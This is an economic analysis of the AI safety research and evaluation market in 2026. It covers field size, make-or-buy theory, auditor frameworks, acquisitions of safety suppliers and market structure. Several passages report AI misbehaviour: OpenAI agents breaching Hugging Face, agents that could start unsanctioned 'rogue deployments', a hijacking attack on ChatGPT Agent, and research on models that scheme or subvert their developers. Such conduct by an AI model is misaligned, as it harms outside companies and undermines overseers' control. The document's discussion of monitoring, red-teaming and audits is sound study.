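Some safety findings are by-products of building and using more capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company first released only to some of its own staff. The staff saw failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and a monitor that follows a model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. A separate safety organisation would have had to pay for the model and its everyday use to find the same failures.

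This is an economy of scope, because the same spending on the model and its use supported both product development and safety research. The two also share some staff. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that recorded working time on safety and alignment had risen by 77% from January to September, partly because existing researchers had moved from other work.

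Computing power used for a safety experiment is not available for anything else. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical cyberattack abilities. Computing allocated to Astra fell by 59% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so OpenAI slowed one line of research with little reduction in research overall. Combining safety and capabilities work makes safety work cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will do more of it.

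Developers have a commercial reason to pay for tools like Goodfire's because the tools also help with debugging. Safety research with no commercial use depends more on outside funding.

### Who does safety research now

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field are rough. The Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a partly machine-written page last updated in January 2026, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research and 500 work on governance. The headcount is based on a 2025 tally of staff at known organisations, which left out some organisations. The page estimates annual funding at $150 million to $400 million, a range that shows little more than the order of magnitude.

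Of 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, 2,328 were about AI safety, according to an automated count based on titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Only nine were about control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The count excludes preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

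Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Only about 600 papers had a confirmed link to any established safety organisation or funder. The conferences accepted 999 safety papers in the first part of 2026 alone, which seems too many for a field of 600 technical researchers unless many contributors work on safety only part of the time. So the headcount probably understates how many people contribute, while the paper count includes work of little relevance to the most serious risks.

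Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated than authorship. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, in 120 papers, and they credited the next most common philanthropic funder in ten. A field of many small groups can still depend heavily on one funder's judgement.

### Do AI agents lower the minimum scale?

AI agents can do some of the work that a small group would otherwise have to hire people to do. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

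Agents' success rates vary with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents have been weaker at choosing a research direction. In the Princeton team's experiment, the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some promising ideas but soon dropped them based on poor data, and finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. OpenAI researchers who work on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for two recent models. A small group therefore still needs at least one person with good research judgement, even if it needs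 fewer programmers.

Agents also suit small groups because a group can rent one for an hour. Renting turns part of a fixed cost into a running cost, which lowers the minimum efficient scale.

However, the running cost can be very large. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. That median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, while the funding and headcount estimates above imply about $140,000 to $360,000 a year for each person in the safety field, including salary. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but an outside group may have to pay full price.

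Whether cheap labour is enough depends on how easily it can replace computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L in the research equation with a combination of labour and computing, and asks how far one can substitute for the other. A simple version in which they substitute poorly is:

effective research effort = 2KL / (K + L)

K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, including agents. If both start at 1 and agents multiply labour by ten, effort rises to only 1.8. Effort never reaches 2 without more computing power, however many agents the group adds. If labour and computing power were good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2 instead of the 0.5 used here), the tenfold increase in labour would raise effort to 4.3.

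OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. In a survey, its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues.

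There is little good evidence on how AI agents change the minimum scale for safety research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds almost no data on what developers spend on running AI for research, and METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research lack a good human baseline. Based on the limited evidence available, agents probably lower the minimum scale for theory and small-model experiments, where labour is the main cost. They probably raise it for research that needs large training runs, because a group with many agents and few chips will have more experiments than it can run.

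### One large project or many small groups?

The best argument for a large central project is that some equipment is useful only in large amounts. Fifty groups with 32 chips each can't train a frontier model, while one project with 1,600 chips can at least run experiments that none of them could. A central project can also assign people to different problems to reduce duplication and publish its results for everyone.

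Small groups can also reduce duplication if they choose different topics. With λ at 0.75, a hundred researchers split evenly across four unrelated problems produce 41% more than a hundred working on one, if the problems are equally valuable and equally hard. A central project could divide its staff this way, but large projects tend to form around one goal. Critics of the Human Genome Project feared that its narrow aim would discourage other biology research. Some physicists testified against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the US government later cancelled, because they expected it to take money from their own fields.

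Nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work, so putting most researchers on a single plan would be a mistake. It makes more sense for them to share equipment while pursuing different approaches. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, provides accelerators that no university could afford, and scientists from many institutions use them for different experiments. A shared computing centre could similarly support interpretability research and experiments on large open-weight models. It would not help with research on unreleased models, because only their developers can provide access to them.

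## Which safety work can a developer buy, and which must it do itself?

A developer can most easily buy safety work that it can specify in advance and check afterward. Running a benchmark fits that description, but training a model to behave safely and finding out why an agent broke into another company's systems do not.

### Why firms make some things and buy others

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production through prices, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract and perhaps renegotiate it when circumstances change. An employer avoids some of this by telling staff what to do, but a larger firm is harder to run well. A firm should therefore take on more work until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it.

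Economists call the costs of dealing with a supplier **transaction costs**. A firm should buy if:

supplier's price + transaction costs < cost of doing the work + cost of managing it

Economies of scale reduce the supplier's price, but high transaction costs can cancel that saving.

Oliver Williamson, who developed the theory from the 1970s onwards, explained why some purchases cost much more to arrange than others. The main reason is **asset specificity**, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. Suppose an evaluator spends $300,000 adapting its tests to one developer's internal systems, and nobody else would pay more than $50,000 for the result (both figures are invented). Once the evaluator has spent the money, it is better off accepting any price above $50,000 from the developer than selling elsewhere, so the developer can push for a discount of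 almost $250,000. Economists call this hold-up. An evaluator that expects it will demand protection in the contract or refuse to adapt its tests.

An evaluator can also have hold-up power over a developer, because a developer a week from releasing a model can't easily replace the only evaluator that knows its systems.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse because no contract can cover every event. How often a firm needs the work also matters. A firm that investigates one serious incident a year has less reason to keep a permanent team than a firm that investigates an incident every week.

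Bargaining over access is a large transaction cost in AI. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access, even though its chief executive had already promised them employee-like access.

Secrecy also makes safety work harder to buy from outsiders. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Embedding evaluators inside a developer is a compromise between buying the work and doing it in-house. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Even for its more limited test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure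 agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

An outsider's findings are more credible than a developer's own, so a developer may have to buy safety work that it could do more cheaply itself.

### What is for sale

The table covers eleven kinds of safety work, including penetration tests (authorised attacks on a company's computer systems), safeguard classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or answers so that the developer can block them) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). "No market price" means there is no standard service that a buyer could compare between suppliers.

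| Function | How easy it is to specify and check | Access it needs | Who supplies it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark runs | Easy | An ordinary paid account | Testing companies such as Artificial Analysis and Scale AI | Averages of $13 to over $450 in computing per run, in Kapoor and colleagues' tests |
| Expert red-teaming | Hours are easy to specify, findings are not | The model, preferably with few safeguards | Specialist firms; Dreadnode and Promptfoo for automated attacks | Negotiated for experts; some automated tools are free |
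| Biology and cyber testing | Partly | The model with few safeguards, sometimes classified information | Government institutes and non-profits such as SecureBio | No market price |
| Penetration testing | Fairly easy | The company's networks and software | Security firms | Quoted for each job |
| Safeguard classifiers | Easy at first, harder as attackers adapt | The text of requests and answers | Cloud companies; Meta gives away its Llama Guard models | Free, or a charge for the amount of text |
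| Monitoring software | Easy for record-keeping, hard for new kinds of misbehaviour | Logs of what agents do | Software firms such as Fiddler | Usually a subscription |
| Certification to a management standard | Easy | Documents and interviews with staff | Accredited firms such as Schellman | Quoted for each client |
| Interpretability tools | Hard for frontier models | The model's weights and internal activity | Goodfire | No market price |
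| Incident investigation | Hard | Logs, code and staff | Non-profits such as METR | No market price |
| Safety cases | Hard | Everything the developer knows about the model's risks | The developer, though outsiders can check parts | No market price |
| Safety training | Very hard | Weights, training data and the training system | The developer, though data companies sell some inputs | No market price |

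**Certification** is easy to buy partly because it provides less assurance than the other services. Management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, set requirements for a company's procedures, but a company can have an orderly process for approving releases and still approve a dangerous model.

**Safeguard classifiers** are closer to an ordinary product. A classifier scores each request or answer, and the developer blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A buyer can test several classifiers on the same examples and compare how many dangerous requests each catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Since a basic classifier only reads text, the same product can protect many companies' models, so its asset specificity is low.

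Choosing a classifier's threshold is harder. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and buys a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of flagged requests would be harmless. The right threshold depends on the developer's users and on how much harm a missed request could do, and the developer knows both better than the vendor does.

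Attackers also look for ways past a classifier, so somebody has to keep updating it. A vendor with many customers can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. A frontier developer can build classifiers that use its model's internal activity as well as its text. It makes sense for small developers to buy a classifier and adjust the threshold, and for frontier developers to build their own.

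**Monitoring software** also sells to many customers. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes Fiddler's product, which traces agents' decisions, flags changes in behaviour, keeps records for auditors and works with several common frameworks for building agents. A company that uses agents to answer customers can probably buy most of what it needs. A frontier developer whose agents write its own training code has to connect the monitor to private systems, and much of that work is no use to anyone else.

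**Red-teaming** covers both known attacks and new ones. Dreadnode's software tries more than 100 known attack methods against a model and ranks the problems it finds by severity. Finding new attacks still takes skilled people. The attack that CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and OpenAI reports that it worked about half the time. A developer couldn't have specified that finding in a contract beforehand. It can buy testers' hours, but if they find nothing, it can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the testers weren't skilled enough.

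Penetration testing has the same weakness, but security firms have sold it for decades, and buyers and sellers know roughly what a competent job involves. Biology and cyber testing of AI models is newer, and some of it requires information that a private firm can't lawfully hold. A developer may need a government partner for that part, whatever its budget.

**Incident investigation** is hard to specify because nobody yet knows what happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Employees can work on such a problem for months,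 so a developer needs its own investigators even if it brings in outsiders to make the findings credible.

Outsiders can check a **safety case** one claim at a time. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI covers four claims, including that strong tests do not provoke models into subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, will examine how good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are and what they miss. OpenAI still has to assemble the argument and supply most of the evidence.

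**Safety training** is the clearest case for in-house work. It changes the model's weights and can affect the model's other abilities, so developers have to adjust it along with the rest of training. They can buy some of the inputs, such as labelled examples of good and bad answers. Goodfire has developed methods for retraining a behaviour by targeting particular parts of a model's internals, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). Methods like these could eventually let developers buy parts of safety training.

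**Interpretability tools** have uses beyond AI developers. Goodfire has used its techniques on a medical model to find a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The general techniques are valuable to many customers, but the work of adapting them to one developer's unreleased frontier model is not.

### Two frameworks for dividing the work

Coase and Williamson explain which arrangement costs the firm least. Their reasoning favours keeping a task in-house if it involves secrets and investment specific to one developer. A government has to ask whether the public can trust the result, and that often favours having someone outside the developer do the same sensitive tasks.

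*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine industries or parts of industries: aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, telecoms devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All the cases are American except online platforms, for which the paper uses the European Union's rules.

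They rated each case from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including the uncertainty of the risk, the harm to outsiders, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, and public bodies do much of the auditing in both. Accounting and telecoms devices averaged 1.43, and private auditors do most of the work there. The estimate for advanced AI ran from 1.7 to 2.86, so the average alone is weak evidence for either public or private auditing.

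Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive or claims are expensive to check, the auditor should be a public body or somebody a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. This matters most when there are many audits to do and they are less critical.
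3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

The study therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI, especially tests that examine a model's internals. Private firms could audit governance and security and run standard benchmarks, with public oversight. The study describes how existing regimes work but does not measure which of them work well, so the pattern it found could include old mistakes as well as good practice.

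They also depart from Williamson by using auditors' salaries to measure how specialised the skills are, which they treat as a form of asset specificity. But a salary may be high because many employers want the same person, in which case the skill is scarce but not tied to one relationship. The knowledge an auditor gains from a year inside one developer's systems is a better example of a specific asset.

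In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues adapt this framework to the question of who should design the tests, who may not be the people who run them. They consider four routes: a government institute could design the test alone, work with contractors, fund an independent group, or leave the job to AI companies.

The abstract refers to nine criteria, but the text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the designer has good reason to want the risk prevented. The other four concern the method, namely how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skills it requires, and how easily a government could verify that the test works. Officials first use the criteria to identify who can design the test, then choose among those candidates by speed, independence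 and whether anyone could detect a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues assign government the job of testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the test may need classified information and deep access to the model. To study whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, they recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring AI companies to design tests. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need no access to a model's internals.

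Under both frameworks, governments should handle the most sensitive work themselves and use private suppliers where flexibility or volume matters more. Governments should also oversee these suppliers, for example by accrediting them. Some current practice fits this well. CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and government testers have helped red-team the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

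The biggest departure in 2026 concerns deep access. OpenAI selected four private organisations and agreed separate terms with each. ITPro reports that their access can extend to source code, depending on the assessment. Stein and colleagues would accept an auditor chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and neither is true of work on whether a model might subvert its developers. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that governments negotiate access for evaluators, but the auditors Balesni saw were negotiating with OpenAI themselves.

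Staffing is probably part of the explanation. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a government would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI properly in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They scaled other regulators to the size of the AI industry, which gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. Urgency also matters. By Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria, the quickest capable group should design a test when harm may be close, and private evaluators were available in the months after the Hugging Face breach. That justifies using them, but not letting the developer set the terms.

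### Buying the supplier

A developer that finds contracts too slow or too risky can buy the supplier. It gets the staff and tools, and it no longer has to worry about hold-up or about secrets reaching a rival through a shared contractor. However, the supplier's tests of that developer then become first-party work, so the developer can't get independent assessment this way.

| Supplier | Main product | Buyer | Reported price | Access for other customers |
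|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Training data and evaluations | Meta, June 2025 (49% stake) | About $15 billion | Continued, but some customers left |
| Humanloop | Evaluation platform | Anthropic, August 2025 (hired the team) | – | Ended September 2025 |
| Neptune | Software for tracking training runs | OpenAI, December 2025 | Under $400 million | Ended March 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Red-teaming and evaluation tools | OpenAI, March 2026 | – | OpenAI promised to keep the tools open source |
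| Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | Anaconda, August 2026 | – | Part of Anaconda's platform |
| Opaque | Secure computing for AI | Anthropic, October 2026 | – | Unclear |
| Fiddler | Monitoring | CrowdStrike, November 2026 | $400 million | Planned as a CrowdStrike product |
| Dreadnode | Automated red-teaming | CrowdStrike, November 2026 | $95 million | Planned as a CrowdStrike product |

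The dates are those of the announcements, and CrowdStrike had not yet completed its two purchases in November. The list isn't complete. Large security vendors had already started buying firms that test and protect AI systems. For example, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported one of the latest deals by a developer. SecurityWeek counted 13 security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

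OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a safety supplier, but became a customer instead. OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while staff were trying to understand the security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February and would have made the deal the most expensive purchase of a safety supplier. A fuller account of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

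### Has any buyer shut out its rivals?

**Foreclosure** happens when a company that owns a supplier refuses to serve rivals, or serves them on worse terms, and so weakens competition. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the European Commission's established test has three steps: whether a merged company could foreclose rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer.

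The incentive is a comparison of two profits. Let A be the profit the supplier makes by selling to rivals, and let D be the extra profit its owner makes when rivals without the supplier lose business to it. Foreclosure pays if:

D > A

Suppose a testing firm makes $5 million a year from its owner's rivals, and the owner keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. If the firm stopped serving them, the owner would need $25 million of extra sales to make up the loss. For a developer with sales of $20 billion, that is an increase of about 0.13%. These figures are invented, but they show that a large AI developer could profit from foreclosure even if it did rivals only slight damage. The case therefore depends mostly on whether the rivals can find another supplier.

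Neptune is the closest to a real example. OpenAI had used Neptune's software for more than a year before buying the company, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to keep the tools for itself and end access for others. Neptune's website claimed more than 60,000 AI researchers as users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* confirms that the hosted service closed permanently on 6 March 2026.

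OpenAI's purchase of Neptune removed a supplier from the market, and customers lost access, but there is no evidence of the harm to competition that would make this foreclosure. Neptune helped its customers move to competing platforms, so substitutes existed, and no rival developer is known to have fallen behind. In a statement that Neptune published, OpenAI's chief scientist also gave an ordinary reason for the purchase, which was to build the tools deep into OpenAI's training system.

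Humanloop gave its customers less time, telling them on 13 August 2025 that its platform would close on 8 September (Humanloop, 2025). *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) explains that Anthropic had hired the founders and several engineers without technically acquiring the company's assets or intellectual property. A small supplier's main asset is its people, so a developer can take it off the market by hiring them. Humanloop mostly served businesses that were building AI applications, and again there is no sign that a rival developer was left without an alternative supplier.

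Some customers chose to leave Scale AI. Meta's 49% stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Meta also hired Scale's founder. Google, Microsoft and xAI were soon looking to distance themselves from Scale, according to reports cited in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI's finance chief said OpenAI would stay, but days later the company confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). OpenAI said it had begun winding down before the investment, so Meta's stake doesn't explain every departure. A supplier that works for competing developers has to keep their secrets, and if one of them owns part of it, it can lose the others' business even if it never refuses a customer.

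OpenAI (2026) promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tools after buying the company. Businesses use these tools to compare models from different developers, including Anthropic and Google, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI can't take back code already released under an open licence, but it could add the best new features only to Frontier, its platform for business agents, which would be partial foreclosure. There's no evidence so far that it has. A more immediate problem is that OpenAI now owns a tool that businesses use to compare its models with its competitors' models.

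CrowdStrike and Anaconda have much less reason to exclude anyone, because they don't compete with frontier developers and gain from selling to as many companies as possible. Opaque, which Anthropic has acquired, is harder to judge. According to Dumitrescu's *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*, its technology produces cryptographic evidence of which program ran, where, and under what rules. Auditors could use such evidence to check a developer's claims without relying on its word. If Anthropic kept the technology to itself, other developers and their auditors would have to find or build a substitute, although they could build on several open projects to which Opaque has contributed.

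Losing Goodfire would probably have hurt rivals more than losing any of the other suppliers. Its specialists would be harder to replace than software for tracking experiments, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in the company in 2025. An exclusive deal with OpenAI could have forced other developers to build their own interpretability teams or go without. The largest developers already have such teams, so the loss would have mainly affected smaller ones.

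## Who sells evaluations and audits, and how many sellers can the market support?

Most organisations that evaluate frontier models have a few dozen staff, and several rely more on donations or investors than on sales. They are part of a much larger assurance industry, most of which never examines a frontier model. Spending by frontier developers alone would probably support only a handful of competing auditors.

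### The sellers

| Seller | Legal form | Staff and money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Risk assessments, tests of monitoring, incident investigations |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, client fees and some philanthropy | Research on deceptive models, evaluations, monitoring software |
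| Vals AI | Company | About 30 staff; $40 million raised in August 2026 | Benchmarks of professional work |
| Goodfire | Company | $150 million raised at a $1.25 billion valuation | Interpretability |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Over 400 AI specialists at the time of the takeover announcement | AI consulting, red-teaming, alignment assessments |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards |

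The staff numbers for METR and Vals AI come from CNBC (2026), which also compared METR's $71 million with the $13.6 million in contributions it reported to the US tax authority for 2024. The $71 million is about five times the 2024 figure, but METR's yearly budget has probably grown by less, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative, which is more than the contributions METR reported from all donors that year.

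METR uses AI companies' models for free but accepts no money from the companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR's work has shifted from testing models towards examining companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations for 2025 and two for 2026. Its *Updates* page also records four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two tests of developers' monitoring systems in roughly the first ten months of 2026. This work is specific to each company, so METR will gain less from volume than a benchmark seller does.

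METR can gain from working with several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

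Apollo Research, formerly a nonprofit, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists evaluations as the company's second research priority, after understanding whether future models will scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Apollo also sells Watcher, a program that monitors coding agents and can block their actions.

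Two other nonprofits have narrower specialities. Transluce concentrates on models' behaviour, and its first engagement at OpenAI lasts six weeks. SecureBio works on biological risks. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models handle practical laboratory problems, and writing the questions requires expert virologists.

Vals AI began 2026 with eight employees. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the company's revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and its customer base has doubled. If those figures cover comparable periods, the average customer is paying about four times as much. Vals AI became known for tests of legal, financial and medical work and has recently added benchmarks for cyber and mental-health risks, according to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026). Goodfire, whose funding announcement gives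 the valuation in the table, sells access to its techniques and specialists more than it sells tests.

Faculty is by far the largest of the private groups in the table, although most of its staff have probably never evaluated a frontier model. It has served more than 250 customers and built a Covid-19 early warning system for Britain's National Health Service, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For each company, that minimum averages $200 million a year, nearly 15 times METR's contributions in 2024.

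Government institutes test models without charging the developer. They also support the private sellers. The UK institute helps fund METR, and at least one government unit uses METR's free software for running evaluations. Scale AI, the US institute's partner, argued that without such arrangements governments would have to build their own costly testing facilities.

It is hard to start a business selling tests of dangerous capabilities because METR and the public institutes charge developers nothing for them. This may be one reason commercial money has gone mostly into benchmarks, interpretability and monitoring software, which ordinary businesses also buy.

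### A small market inside a large one

Official figures for AI assurance cover a much bigger industry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, with an estimated 12,500 employees and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus what it spends on goods and services from others, so it is smaller than revenue. The average company had 24 people working on assurance and added about £1.9 million.

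The count of 524 companies comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a government analysis published in November 2024, and uses a broad definition. Only 84 of the companies specialised in AI assurance, and many of the others were AI developers or general consultancies that offered it alongside their main business. The roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market, and elsewhere puts the number of "UK-based assurance firms" at 161. The broad definition covers companies that could not take over METR's work at OpenAI, such as one that checks a bank's lending software for bias.

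The number of companies is also a poor guide to quality. The roadmap found that customers had trouble judging the existing certificates for AI assurance skills, and that none of these certificates came from an organisation accredited by Britain's national accreditation service.

Forecasts for this market vary even more than the counts. The 2024 analysis projected £6.53 billion by 2035, while the roadmap, published less than a year later, projected over £18.8 billion. Both start from about £1 billion in 2024, so the lower forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%. The roadmap's figure applies only if the country overcomes barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it is largely a forecast of how many businesses will use AI. That makes it a poor guide to frontier evaluation, which has only a few large customers.

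### When specialists appear

George Stigler's *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) explains why young industries have few specialist suppliers. A firm carries out many functions, some of which get cheaper with volume. While the industry is small, no specialist in one of these functions can find enough customers to cover its costs, so each firm does the work itself. As the industry grows, firms hand those functions to specialists. Stigler's examples included the gunmakers of Birmingham around 1860, who bought barrels, locks and other parts from separate workshops and often had no factory of their own.

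The condition can be written down. Let H be what a developer spends each year on doing a type of safety work itself, F the specialist's annual fixed cost, t the cost of dealing with an outside supplier, and n the number of customers. If the other costs are the same either way, the specialist is cheaper when:

F/n + t < H, and therefore n > F/(H − t)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the work costs each developer $2 million a year in-house. A specialist needs $6 million a year to cover the work, its own management and secure systems, plus $500,000 per contract for legal and security costs. The specialist would need more than four customers to charge less than the in-house cost and still cover its expenses. With only three, it would fail, and the developers would keep doing the work themselves.

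Two sellers, Apollo Research and Goodfire, fit this account well. Apollo changed its legal form because it expected a larger market, and Goodfire stayed independent so that it could sell to several developers.

METR does not fit Stigler's account, in which specialists emerge once volume makes them cheaper than in-house work. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR alone in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. It had almost no market to serve, and donors funded it. Stigler's comparison assumes that a firm could do the same work in-house, but a developer can't produce an independent opinion of itself. Demand for independence can therefore support an outside evaluator long before volume makes it the cheaper choice.

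This difference also affects prices. In Stigler's account, the first specialist has a monopoly but can't raise its price much, because its customers would go back to doing the work themselves. A developer that has promised an outside audit no longer has that alternative, so a sole auditor could charge more.

### How many sellers?

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton used a simple model of competition that relates the number of sellers to the size of the market. Let S be buyers' total annual spending, F each seller's annual fixed cost, c the cost of one more evaluation and N the number of sellers.

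When N identical sellers each decide how many evaluations to offer, the price settles at cN/(N − 1). A fraction 1/N of each dollar of sales is then left over after running costs. Each seller has sales of S/N, so it has S/N² left to pay its fixed cost. New sellers enter until that sum only just covers F:

S/N² = F, and therefore N = √(S/F)

If buyers spent a hypothetical $100 million a year and each seller had a hypothetical fixed cost of $4 million, the market would support five sellers. Quadrupling spending to $400 million would only double the number of sellers to ten.

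| Total annual spending | Sellers | Sales per seller | Share of sales left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 | $20 million | 20% |
| $400 million | 10 | $40 million | 10% |
| $1.6 billion | 20 | $80 million | 5% |

The number of sellers grows slowly because competition lowers prices. If sellers could keep the 20% margin, $400 million would support 20 of them instead of 10. Competition can also be stronger than the model assumes. If identical sellers undercut each other until the price reached c, none could cover its fixed cost, and only one would survive.

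The formula assumes that all sellers offer the same service at the same cost, that total spending stays the same whatever the price, and that anyone can enter the market. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI evaluation, but the formula is useful for order-of-magnitude estimates.

Six companies had models near the top of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a continuous audit at AAL-3 would cost several million dollars a year. If each company paid $5 million a year for one, total spending would be $30 million a year. With a fixed cost of $4 million per auditor, N is 2.7, so the market would have room for two auditors. If the six companies bought only AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the market would have room for one.

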